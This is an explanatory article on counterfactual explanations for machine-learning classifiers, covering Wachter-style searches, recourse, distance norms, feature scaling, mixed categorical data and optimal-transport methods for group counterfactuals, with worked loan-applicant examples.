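# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers: transport cost, plausibility and what they measure about usefulness

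## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it is for

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in a person's case for an automated system to decide otherwise. In the usual example, a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, and she is told that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used these figures in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which introduced this kind of explanation to machine learning. The applicant learns one fact about herself that the decision depended on, and a value of it that would have changed the outcome, but nothing about how the software works internally.

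A classifier is a function, usually learned from past cases, that assigns a case to a class, such as "approve" or "refuse", based on a description of the case. The items in the description are its features. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) uses the example of Alice, a fictional mortgage applicant with four features: income, credit score, education and age. Each applicant is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides that space into regions, and the border between "approve" and "refuse" is the decision boundary. Alice's actual features are the factual case, x. A counterfactual, x′, is an altered version of Alice on the other side of the boundary. There is usually more than one counterfactual. Alice might cross the boundary by earning $10,000 more, taking a master's degree, or some mixture of the two.

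### The definition and the search

Out of all the altered inputs that would change the decision, the standard definition picks the nearest. Write f for the classifier, y′ for the desired class and d for a rule that puts a number on how far apart two cases are. The counterfactual is then the solution of

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′.

The condition on the right makes x′ a counterfactual, and the minimisation keeps it close to the real applicant. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) still start from this form in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, replacing the distance with a general cost, and note that it remains widely used.

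A strict condition is awkward for the optimisation routines that machine learning relies on, because a class label jumps at the boundary and gives no hint beforehand of which way to go. Wachter and colleagues therefore turned the condition into a penalty:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the classifier's numerical score for the altered case, and y′ is the target score. The squared term is zero when the two are equal and grows as they get further apart. The distance term grows as the altered case gets further from the applicant. The weight λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance term.

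The search keeps the classifier's parameters fixed and changes only x′. x′ starts at a random point, and an optimiser (Wachter and colleagues used Adam, which also trains neural networks) moves it in small steps that lower the sum. The search then increases λ and runs the optimiser again, repeating this until the score is close enough to the target. Because the search can settle in a local minimum rather than the lowest point overall, the whole procedure restarts from several random points. The best result becomes the counterfactual, and the others can serve as alternatives.

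λ has to rise because a low value can leave the solution well short of the target score. Suppose income is the only feature, the score rises in a straight line from 0 at £30,000 to 1 at £45,000, and the distance is the change in income in units of £15,000. If the starting income is £30,000 and the target score is 1, the sum is lowest at £37,500 with λ = 1, which is only halfway to the target. With λ = 10 it is lowest at £44,250, and with λ = 100 at £44,925. The solution doesn't reach £45,000 at any finite λ, so someone has to choose a tolerance. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, a model of diabetes risk, they searched for a risk score of 0.5 and accepted counterfactuals that score 0.51.

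Papers differ in where they put λ. Artelt and colleagues put it on the cost term instead, so in their version a larger λ means a shorter move. The word "nearest" is also often too strong, because most existing methods find an altered input that changes the decision without guaranteeing that no closer one exists. According to the same survey, finding the nearest one is computationally hard for ensembles of models and for most single models, so no algorithm is likely to do it in reasonable time on every large case. Decision trees are among the exceptions.

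### Recourse and adversarial examples

A refused applicant can ask why she was refused and what she should do now. The literature disagrees about which question a counterfactual answers. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis, treats counterfactual scenarios as an answer to the first. Verma and colleagues treat them as an answer to the second. In their example, "CreditScore was too low" explains the refusal, while the counterfactual tells the applicant what to change. Both readings are possible because a counterfactual is only a fact about the classifier, and whether it is also a good plan depends on matters outside the classifier.

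Recourse is a counterfactual offered as a plan of action, and it has to meet more demands than an explanation does. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a job applicant who would have got an interview had she been three years younger. That may be true, and it would explain a good deal, but nobody can act on it. Even when a feature can be changed, counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, "but not how to get there", as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) put it in *Algorithmic Recourse*.

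Recourse also has to remain valid until the loan applicant reapplies, whereas an explanation only has to be true of the decision on the day it was made. By the time she has raised her income she may be two years older, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a counterfactual for a complex model may no longer hold once other features have changed. The bank must also still be using the same classifier. Verma and colleagues observe that newer methods build in some of these requirements, which has blurred the line between counterfactual explanations and recourse.

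The other related concept is the adversarial example, an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A well-known one is a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. The search for such inputs is nearly the same as the search described above, since both look for a small change that alters the class. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also hold that the two are formally equivalent, and that they differ in what their features mean. An applicant can make sense of a different income but not of small differences in several hundred pixels.

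Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, rejects the equivalence with a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. This classifier still has a decision boundary, so it has counterfactuals. For example, a picture of a 3 has some nearest picture of a 9. But it has no adversarial examples, because those require the classifier to make an error. A lesser difference is that an attacker only needs an input close to the original, whereas a counterfactual, on his definition, is the closest. In his loan example, a bank's online form asks about pets, and an applicant gets the money by claiming two more than she has, though nothing about her has changed.

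The argument holds as a point about definitions, but it is less help to anyone running the search, because the formula doesn't include the correct class of the altered case. The two families of methods also don't always return different results. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent. A counterfactual can therefore be close to the original case and change the decision, yet still amount to advice to report more pets. This is one reason many researchers also want a counterfactual to resemble real cases.

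### Understanding, contesting, changing the outcome

Wachter and colleagues proposed that explanations of automated decisions should help the people affected understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get the result they want from the current model.

One of their experiments shows how someone might contest a decision. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using a dataset known to produce biased models. For five students, they asked what changes would bring the predicted grade to the average. For both black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising the exam score, which is evidence that race affected their predictions. For the three white students, only the exam score changed. Race may still have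 affected their predictions, since a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a prediction depends on.

Huang and Grote develop this further. A person seeking recourse looks ahead to a future decision and assumes that the existing one was in order, while a person who contests a decision suspects an error in it. The two purposes also tend to involve different features, since recourse needs features that a person can change and a complaint of discrimination usually rests on features that she cannot, such as race or age. They describe a job applicant, Kenji, for whom one more year of experience is the smallest sufficient change, although being white would also have got him hired. A method that returns only the nearest counterfactual would show Kenji that he needs more experience but not the grounds for his complaint, which an employer might prefer. A single counterfactual therefore cannot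 be expected to serve both purposes. Full disclosure requires checking every combination of attributes, because a model may favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. Two yes-or-no attributes require three counterfactuals, and five require 31.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affords "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such binding right. The case concerned a customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. Giving her only a complex formula would not satisfy the right, but the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a variation in her personal data would have led to a different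 result.

The wording permits counterfactual information but does not require it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a legal overview, treats the old dispute over whether the right exists as settled. Many variations would have changed the result, but the Court prescribed no method for choosing which one a company should report.

### What "useful" can mean

Everyone in this field wants counterfactuals to be useful, and the word covers at least five different outcomes for the person who receives one.

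- She understands the classifier, in the sense that she can predict what it will do with other cases or with a changed version of her own.
- She is satisfied with the explanation and, when asked, rates it as clear or helpful.
- She accepts the decision as justified.
- She is willing to act on the counterfactual.
- She succeeds: she makes the changes, reapplies and gets the loan.

Almost any combination of these can occur without the others. The sentence about £45,000 is easy to grasp and may please the applicant, but it gives her only one point beyond the boundary and tells her little about how the bank would treat her sister. She may understand the classifier very well, discover that her age counted against her, and refuse to accept the decision for that reason. If the decision was faulty, her acceptance would be a bad sign. She may willingly act on the advice and still be refused because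 the bank has replaced its model in the meantime. Or she may follow the advice and get the loan without ever knowing why the advice worked.

Research on recourse has mostly taken for granted the link between the computed plan and the person's response. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima say the field's basic assumption is that people accept and act on the plan with the smallest gap between their present and desired states, and that this has not been empirically verified. Accepting a plan, in their sense, concerns willingness to act on it, so a person can accept a plan and still think the refusal unjust. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish helping people understand a decision system from enabling them to change their outcome, and found that few user studies had compared the many available methods on either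 goal.

What researchers usually report instead are scores that a computer can produce without asking anybody. Four of them recur:

- Validity is whether the altered input really changes the classifier's decision.
- Proximity is the distance between the factual case and the counterfactual, with a lower value for a smaller change.
- Sparsity is the number or share of features changed, with a lower value for fewer changes.
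- Plausibility is how closely the counterfactual resembles real cases, as computed from data.

The scores can conflict with one another even before anyone tests the explanations on people. Verma and colleagues draw two routes that an applicant could take across the decision boundary. The shorter one ends at a combination of features unlike anything in the training data, and the longer one stays among real cases. Both end points are valid, but ranking them by proximity gives the opposite order from ranking them by plausibility.

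## The view that the smallest change is the most useful

Ranking counterfactuals by proximity assumes that the less a person has to change, the more the explanation helps her. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), which introduced the search method DiCE, offers the intuition that the counterfactuals closest to the original input "can be the most useful to a user".

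The main argument for this view is that smaller changes take less effort. Verma and colleagues point out that if $10,000 more income is enough to get Alice her mortgage, telling her to earn $50,000 more is worse advice, even though both would work. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) gives the extreme example of a tenfold rise in income, which is useless as advice. Some papers equate distance with effort. *MCCE* (2021), which presents another search method, describes distance as a measure of how easy the changes are to act on.

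Another argument for small changes is that people understand shorter explanations more easily. Verma and colleagues repeat this argument, which is associated with Tim Miller's review of social-science research on explanation. Alice may also find it easier to concentrate on her income than on five features at once. The view persists in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), which requires a minimal change and adds that changing few features makes the result easier to interpret.

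Distance is also easy to compute. It requires only the applicant's features, the altered features and a rule for comparing them. A lender can do this for everyone it refuses, without recruiting participants, whether the classifier is a decision tree or a neural network. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) trained a credit model on data without anyone under 35. They found, without using questionnaires, that the median young adult this model refused had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles to be approved, against 14 under a model trained on all ages.

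A less familiar argument for the smallest change comes from Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that people could use counterfactuals to check their data for errors. Suppose errors in different features of an applicant's file are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which each further unit of error is less likely than the last by the same factor. The probability of a set of errors then depends only on the sum of their sizes, so the counterfactual with the smallest total change is the most likely set of errors to have turned an approval into a refusal. This reason for preferring small changes doesn't depend on the effort they take, but it holds only if errors arise in this way.

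Several of these researchers hedge the claim about effort. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, write that people minimise the change "in the hope" that it will take the least effort in real life. Wachter and colleagues warn that the smallest change may not always be the most helpful. Mothilal and colleagues say that their scores cannot replace behavioural experiments, which other researchers have since run. In a footnote to *GLOBE-CE*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) write that cost is usually a length for counterfactual explanations, whereas for recourse it is meant to be the difficulty of making the change.

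All the arguments also depend on "smallest" having a definite meaning. It has one when there is a single numerical feature, but with several features somebody has to decide how to add up the changes, what units to use and how to handle non-numerical features.

### Four ways to add up changes

Suppose for now that every feature is a number and that all of them are already on a common scale. Let Δⱼ be the change in feature j. The usual rules for turning a list of changes into one length are known as norms (L0 is not strictly a norm, but the name has stuck):

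- L0 is the number of features whose Δⱼ is not zero.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes, |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + …
- L2 is the straight-line distance, √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …).
- L∞, the maximum norm, is the largest single |Δⱼ|.

They can disagree about two plans as simple as these:

| Norm | One feature changes by 0.6 | Three features change by 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| L2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
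| L∞ | 0.60 | 0.25 |

By L0 and L1 the single change is smaller. By L2 and L∞ the three changes are.

Each norm assumes something about how much effort a change takes. Virgolin and Fracaros defend L1 by arguing that, when features are independent, the total effort is the sum of the efforts for each feature, and each effort grows linearly with the size of the change. A second raise of £5,000 then takes as much effort as the first. L1's assumption fails when one action changes two features, as when a new job brings both more money and a better contract, because L1 counts the two changes as separate efforts.

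L2 squares the changes before adding them, so small changes add very little to the total and large ones add a lot. Wachter and colleagues observe that it favours small changes spread over all the variables. That would suit an applicant who finds each further step in the same variable harder than the last, but not one who finds it tiring to change six things at once.

L∞ measures only the largest change to any feature, so smaller changes to other features add nothing. That makes it an odd basis for advice but a good one for an audit, which is how Ustun and colleagues used it. If the smallest achievable L∞ distance is 0.25 on a percentile scale, every successful plan must move some feature by at least 25 percentiles. L0 instead ignores the size of changes, so a raise of £1 and a raise of £50,000 both count as one change.

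Many researchers combine the norms. *GeCo* (2021), a system for computing counterfactuals quickly, uses a weighted sum of L0, L1 and L∞ to limit the number of changes, the average change and the largest change together. De Oliveira and colleagues don't pick weights, because people's preferences differ. They treat the three measures as separate objectives and return every counterfactual that no other one beats on all three, so the applicant has to choose among several answers.

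### Fewer changes or smaller ones

Sparsity is the L0 count and proximity is usually one of the other norms, so the two scores can point to different counterfactuals.

Suppose an applicant needs six more points on a credit score, and each unit of extra income is worth three points and each unit of extra savings two. The nearest counterfactual by L1 distance is two more units of income, which is also the sparsest. If her employer will raise her pay by at most one unit, the nearest counterfactual she can reach is one more unit of income and 1.5 more of savings, a total change of 2.5. Saving three more units instead is a larger total change, but it is sparser because it changes only one feature.

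Virgolin and Fracaros would accept the larger total if it gave her one fewer feature to change, since people can only attend to a limited number. Their distance is the total change (L1) plus λ times the number of features changed (L0), which is 2.5 + 2λ for the mixed plan and 3 + λ for saving alone. Saving alone has the smaller distance when λ is above 0.5. The weight λ is the amount of extra change that someone should accept to have one fewer feature to think about, and its value has to be set.

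L1 is often thought to make this choice unnecessary. Wachter and colleagues chose it partly because it tends to leave most features unchanged. In the example, without the limit on her pay, the applicant would change only her income under L1, because each unit of income adds the most points. Under L2 she would raise her income by 1.38 units and her savings by 0.92. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment on law students, the search with L2 changed both earlier grades and exam scores, while the search with L1 left the grades unchanged.

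This is only a tendency. The limit on pay made L1 change two features, and diminishing returns have the same effect. Suppose the points from income and from savings are each the square root of the units added, and she needs two points. Income alone would take four units, but one unit of each also gives two points and takes only two units in total, so the L1 solution changes both features.

In practice, the search may also fail to return features exactly to their original values. It starts from a random point, where every feature differs from its original value. The L1 penalty pulls each feature back, but the slope of |Δ| changes sign abruptly at zero, so an optimiser that moves in steps may keep crossing zero without landing on it. Before Wachter and colleagues forced race to be either 0 or 1, their L1 search changed one white student's race from 0 to 0.1.

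Mothilal and colleagues therefore add a repair step. After the search, they restore slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision holds. *MCCE* turns the same idea into a score called "redundancy", the number of changed features that could be restored without affecting the decision.

Minimising the number of changed features directly would avoid the repair, but a gradient-based search cannot do this. A feature adds 1 to the count whether it changes by £5 or £5,000, and 0 only if it does not change, so the search cannot use the count to tell which way to move. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) rules the count out of such a search because it is not convex. Virgolin and Fracaros can include it because they use a genetic algorithm, which compares whole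 candidates and needs no gradient.

### Putting the features on one scale

Features come in different units, and searching without rescaling them produces nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues first searched for their law students' counterfactuals using raw values and squared L2 distance. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so changing the grades added far less to the distance. When they restricted race to its two real values, one student's counterfactual raised his grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, and another's had an average of −1.6. After they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the first student's counterfactual average was a believable 2.9.

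Scaling means dividing each change by a typical size for that feature. The choice of divisor is another assumption about how hard each feature is to change, because a larger divisor makes the same change count as smaller.

Each change can be divided by the feature's range, the gap between its highest and lowest values in the data, so that a change across the whole range counts as 1. Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, preferred the range to the standard deviation because it was easier to calculate and because the standard deviation meant little in the mixed populations he had in mind. But a single extreme value can distort the measure. If one applicant has an income of £10 million, everyone else's raises count as almost nothing.

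The range also tends to grow as data accumulate. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated a strongly skewed feature and found that the average distance between two random cases was 0.17 with 50 cases and 0.09 with 500. The same raise can therefore count as about half as large a change because the bank has collected more records.

Scaling by the **standard deviation** gives steadier results than scaling by the range. In the same simulations with 500 cases, the average distance was between 0.77 and 1.15 across four differently shaped distributions, compared with 0.09 to 0.49 under range scaling. The skewed feature still had the lowest average distance, so a skewed feature such as wealth tends to count for less than a symmetrical one such as height.

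The **median absolute deviation (MAD)** is the median of how far each person is from the group's median. For incomes of 22, 26, 30, 38 and 400 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the deviations are 8, 4, 0, 8 and 370, and the MAD is 8. If the richest person earned 40 thousand instead of 400 thousand, the range would shrink from 378 thousand to 18 thousand, but the MAD would still be 8 thousand.

Wachter and colleagues recommended L1 with this scaling as a first choice, to be refined for the task. It resists outliers and lets a feature that varies widely in the data vary widely in the counterfactual too. But variation between people is a poor guide to how easily one person can change. Age varies widely between applicants, though none of them can become younger. Whether an applicant has a phone number on file may vary very little, yet an applicant without one can add it in a minute.

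The MAD also fails when more than half of the people share one value, because it is then 0 and the formula divides by it. Most borrowers have never defaulted, for example, so the median number of defaults and the median deviation from it are both 0. Any yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1 has the same problem unless the two answers are evenly split. Software that treats the result of the division as infinity will never change such a feature, however easy the change might be.

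*DECE* (2020), a tool for exploring counterfactuals visually, divides the change in a feature by (1 + MAD) × range, so the result stays finite even when the MAD is zero. But adding 1 to the MAD makes the result depend on the unit. For a raise of £12,000, with a MAD of £8,000 and a range of £100,000, the result in pounds is 12,000 / (8,001 × 100,000), or about 0.000015. In thousands of pounds, it is 12 / (9 × 100), or about 0.013, which is nearly 900 times as large.

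Ustun and colleagues measure a change by its **percentile shift**, the difference between the old and new values' percentiles in the population. This removes units and limits the effect of outliers. By default, a shift of one percentile counts the same in every feature, which they acknowledge assumes that all features are equally hard to change. An expert can adjust this. The size of a shift depends on how many people are overtaken. A raise of £2,000 may pass 6% of the population where incomes are crowded together, but near the top it passes almost nobody and so counts as almost no change.

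For advice to individuals, Ustun and colleagues prefer a logarithmic cost, because they consider a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income harder than one from the 50th to the 55th. If Q and Q′ are the percentiles before and after the move, written as fractions, the cost is the absolute value of log((1 − Q′)/(1 − Q)). This is 0.11 for the move from the 50th to the 55th percentile and 0.69 for the move from the 90th to the 95th.

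That fits incomes, where higher values are rarer and presumably harder to reach, but not debts, which the applicant wants to lower, because going from the 10th percentile of debt to the 5th has a cost of only 0.05. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) adds the absolute value of log(Q′/Q), which raises the cost of that move to 0.75, the same as a move from the 90th percentile to the 95th. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) combine plain percentile shifts using both the L1 and L2 norms, but concede that predicting how people will respond to an explanation is very hard.

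### Features that are not numbers

The values of a categorical feature, such as a temporary or permanent contract, can't be subtracted from each other. The simplest rule assigns a distance of 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes.

Mothilal and colleagues chose the 0/1 mismatch over alternatives based on how common each category is, arguing that a degree is hard to get whatever share of the population has one. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the 0/1 mismatch, which assigns the same distance to getting a new degree as to changing the answer to "purpose of the loan". It also treats all switches within a feature as equal, so moving from nursing to midwifery is as far as moving from nursing to aviation.

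For ordered categories, a finer measure is to number the levels and divide the difference in rank by the largest possible difference. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) takes this formula from the ecologist János Podani. With four levels of education (school, bachelor's, master's, doctorate), each step counts as a distance of one third. A doctorate is then further from school than a bachelor's degree is, but all steps are equally long.

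Optimisers need numbers, so many methods use one-hot encoding, which turns a category into one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. A temporary contract becomes (1, 0) and a permanent one (0, 1). Switching changes both columns, so the L1 cost is 2 and the L2 cost is √2, or about 1.41. The L0 cost is also 2 if it counts columns instead of features. These values follow from the encoding and the choice of norm, not from a judgement about contracts.

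The encoding also lets a search return a contract that is 0.6 temporary and 0.4 permanent. Mothilal and colleagues penalise columns that do not sum to 1, then pick the category with the largest value. Wachter and colleagues' first search gave a student a race of −0.4, so they ran the search once for each permitted value of race and kept the result closer to the student's original data.

To cover numbers and categories in a single distance, researchers most often turn to Gower. He designed his coefficient to measure how similar two individuals are, with biological classification as his main example. For features 1 to p, the corresponding distance is the average

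d(x, x′) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₚ) / p,

where dⱼ is the change divided by the range if feature j is a number, and 0 or 1 if it is a category. Each feature contributes between 0 and 1, which looks fair. *MCCE* uses it to compare counterfactual methods, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* uses it to measure how far language models' counterfactuals are from the minimum.

*Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) found in simulations that Gower's distance gives categories much more weight than numbers. A category contributes 1 whenever two people differ on it, while a number contributes 1 only when they are at opposite ends of its range, which almost never happens. Van de Velden and colleagues put the average contribution of a normally distributed number at 0.19 in a sample of 500. A category with two equally common values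 contributes 0.5 on average, since two random people differ on it half the time.

### The exchange rate between numbers and categories

Consider an applicant with an income of £30,000 and a temporary contract, and suppose that either of two changes would get her the loan. Counterfactual A raises her income to £42,000. Counterfactual B raises it to £32,000 and makes her contract permanent. In this table, L1 adds the changes up:

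| Divisor for income | Cost of switching contract | A | B | Closer | One switch equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, £100,000 | 1 (mismatch) | 0.12 | 1.02 | A | £100,000 |
| MAD, £8,000 | 1 (mismatch) | 1.50 | 1.25 | B | £8,000 |
| MAD, £8,000 | 2 (one-hot) | 1.50 | 2.25 | A | £16,000 |

Gower's average would halve both numbers in the first row and keep their order. Replacing L1 with L2 in the last row reduces B's distance to 1.44 and makes B the closer one again.

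The applicant, the bank and the job market are the same in every row, but the exchange rate differs. This rate is the change in income that counts as equal to one change of category. It is calculated by multiplying the distance added by a change of category by the divisor for income. A requires £10,000 more income than B, while B requires a permanent contract and A does not. So A is closer when the exchange rate is above £10,000, and B is closer when it is below.

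Any distance that combines numbers and categories into one total contains such a rate, even if nobody has written it down. The rate usually comes from the divisor and encoding chosen in preprocessing, not from evidence about what it takes to get a permanent contract. An applicant might gladly give up £20,000 of income for one, or might be able to get one just by asking her manager, and the data in the table are consistent with both.

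Even the number of columns in a dataset can determine how much a switch of category counts relative to a numerical change. Mothilal and colleagues average the numerical changes over the numerical features and the mismatches over the categorical ones. Suppose we add the two averages. Their version of the Adult-Income census data has two numerical features and six categorical ones, so a change of one MAD adds 1/2 and a switch of category adds 1/6. A switch therefore counts as much as a third of a MAD. In their LendingClub loan data, which has four features of each kind, it counts as much as a whole MAD. Deleting an irrelevant column would change this ratio.

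Some distances include an explicit weight for categorical differences relative to numerical ones. *Mixed-type Distance Shrinkage and Selection for Clustering via Kernel Metric Learning* (2023) describes one with a single weight for the whole categorical part. Someone still has to choose that weight. Gower noted in 1971 that adding weights to his formula was no problem, but that finding "a rational set of weights" was harder.

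Van de Velden and colleagues divide each feature's distance by its average over pairs of random cases, so that every feature contributes equally on average. They call the result unbiased, which is a reasonable aim for exploring a dataset, but it gives strange results as a measure of effort. Suppose two random applicants differ by £15,000 in income on average. If one applicant in five has a temporary contract, two random applicants have different contracts 32% of the time, and switching contracts counts as much as a change in income of £15,000 / 0.32, or about £47,000. If only one in twenty has a temporary contract, the figure is about £158,000. Our applicant is therefore further from a permanent job when fewer people have temporary contracts, although one might expect the opposite.

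A single method may also use two rates. DiCE scales numbers to between 0 and 1 and encodes categories as one-hot columns while searching, but its designers score the results with the MAD for numbers and a 0/1 mismatch for categories. With L1, the search scaling would make A the closer of the applicant's two options, while adding the two scoring measures together would make B closer. Mothilal and colleagues knew that scale matters and thought the ideal solution was an interface where people enter their own preferences across features. They offered the 0-to-1 scaling as "a sensible default".

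They also report proximity separately for numbers and categories, as does the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026). Separate scores avoid a hidden exchange rate between the two kinds of change, but choosing the best method overall still requires one. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that DiCE changed fewer categories than the paper's own method but did significantly worse on numbers. The same paper points out that a method that finds counterfactuals for difficult cases has to make larger changes, which raises its average distance. *DiCoFlex* (2025) achieves low distances on numbers but changes more categories than DiCE. A reader who treats a change of category as equivalent to a £100,000 change in a numerical feature could rank these methods in the opposite order from a reader who treats it as equivalent to £8,000.

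## Transport cost for one person and for a group

A distance measures how far one refused applicant is from one accepted profile. A bank that refuses a thousand people could add up their distances and look for the set of recommendations with the smallest total. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies such totals, and several recent methods for finding counterfactuals use it. For one person who is free to move to any accepted profile, the transport cost is the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The two differ only when something restricts where people can end up, such as a limited number of places.

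### What optimal transport computes

Gaspard Monge posed the original transport problem in 1781, when he asked how to move soil for fortifications with the least effort. The problem has a source distribution (how much soil lies at each point), a target distribution (how much each point should receive) and a cost for moving one unit from any point to any other. A solution is a plan that specifies how much soil to move from each source point to each target point.

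With counterfactuals, refused applicants take the place of the soil and accepted profiles are the destinations. Write c(x, x′) for the cost of a single move and π(x, x′) for the share of applicants who move from x to x′. The problem is then to

minimise over π: the sum of π(x, x′) · c(x, x′) over all pairs,

subject to two conditions. The shares that leave each x must add up to the share of applicants who are there, and the shares that arrive at each x′ must add up to what the target distribution allots to it. Monge looked for a map, which sends everything at one point to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich's version of 1942 also allows a plan to split what is at one point between several destinations, which guarantees a solution in many cases where no map exists.

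Suppose a lender has refused Maya and Jonas, and either of them would be acceptable with profile A or profile B. The costs of moving are:

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 3 |
| Jonas | 2 | 5 |

If both are free to choose, both go to A, and the total cost is 1 + 2 = 3. If each profile has room for only one person, sending Maya to A and Jonas to B costs 1 + 5 = 6, while the reverse costs 3 + 2 = 5. The optimal plan sends Maya to B, at a cost of 3 instead of 1. She is closer to A than Jonas is, but sending her to B adds 2 to the total, compared with 3 for sending him. Kantorovich's formulation also allows a lottery that gives each of them an even chance of either profile, with an expected total of 5.5.

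Without the limit on places, the two choices are independent, so the smallest total is the sum of the two smallest distances. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) prove a general form of this in *Transporting the Past*. When the destinations are free, an optimal plan sends every starting point to its nearest permitted point, and with a single starting point the problem reduces to finding the smallest distance. Their result concerns hidden background causes in a causal model rather than the inputs of a classifier, but the geometry is the same. Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* that for a linear classifier the unrestricted group problem splits into one problem per person, each equivalent to Wachter and colleagues' search. When people's counterfactuals are chosen separately, a low transport cost therefore means only that the counterfactuals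 have good proximity.

### When places are limited

Valero-Leal and colleagues describe a housing market in which a separate search for each buyer recommends the same nearest affordable house to all of them. Each recommendation is valid on its own, but only one buyer can buy the house.

In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) estimated how much such limits matter when applicants can turn to several lenders. They trained 15 classifiers to stand in for the lenders, took 200 people whom all 15 rejected, and computed what each person would have to change for each lender to accept them. There were as many places as applicants, but some lenders had many and most had few. The best possible matching gave applicants 84.1% of the benefit they would have had with free choice on a credit dataset, and 83.2% on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. When the researchers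 redistributed the same number of places towards the lenders that applicants preferred, the figure rose to 100% on both datasets, so the shortfall came from how the places were distributed rather than from their total number.

Those percentages depend on how cost is converted into benefit. Khotanlou and colleagues convert a cost c into a benefit of e^(−γc), where γ is a positive number they choose, and maximise the sum of the benefits. This gives little weight to the difference between two high costs. With γ = 1, placing Maya at A and Jonas at B yields a total benefit of 0.37, and the reverse yields 0.19. The rule now selects the first plan, which has the higher total cost, 6, and gives Jonas the long move. It selects the plan with the smallest total cost only when γ is below about 0.28.

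Even when everyone accepts the individual costs and the number of places, someone must still decide who gets the easier route. Khotanlou and colleagues also tried a rule that prioritizes the people with the least benefit. On COMPAS, it doubled the lowest benefit any matched person received, from about 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced the total benefit by 3.4%.

### Collective counterfactuals

Ordinary counterfactuals tend to lie just past the decision boundary, because the shortest route across it ends there. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) argues that if many people follow such advice, they will crowd into the same area and compete, which raises the cost for all of them. The paper compares this to a navigation system that sends every driver down the road that would be fastest for one driver alone.

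Their remedy is to fix the destinations in advance. They take a band of accepted profiles along the boundary, just wide enough to contain a chosen share δ of the population. The plan must spread the refused applicants over the whole band in the same proportions as the people already there, at the smallest total transport cost. Maya's move to B is a small example, in which the band has two profiles and each receives half of the applicants.

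In a test on artificial data with two features and δ = 0.2, the collective plan had a higher total transport cost than the separate nearest counterfactuals, because some applicants had to move to the far parts of the band. Ehyaei and colleagues also replaced the strict requirement with a penalty for failing to match the band. With the penalty's weight at 0, the result was close to the ordinary counterfactuals. As they raised the weight to 1, the applicants spread out more evenly and the total transport cost rose.

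Such a plan requires some people to do more than they need to. Maya could get the loan at a cost of 1, and if she knows this she has no reason to accept advice that costs 3. Optimal transport offers one answer, because every such problem has a companion problem about prices. If A carried a surcharge of between 2 and 3, Maya would prefer B and Jonas would still prefer A, so both would choose their assigned profile voluntarily. Ehyaei and colleagues interpret these prices as those of a competitive market in which intermediaries buy loans from banks and sell them to applicants. But a lender that only gives advice charges no such surcharge, so Maya would probably choose A. The nearest counterfactual is also still the more informative explanation of why she was refused, because it shows how close she came to approval.

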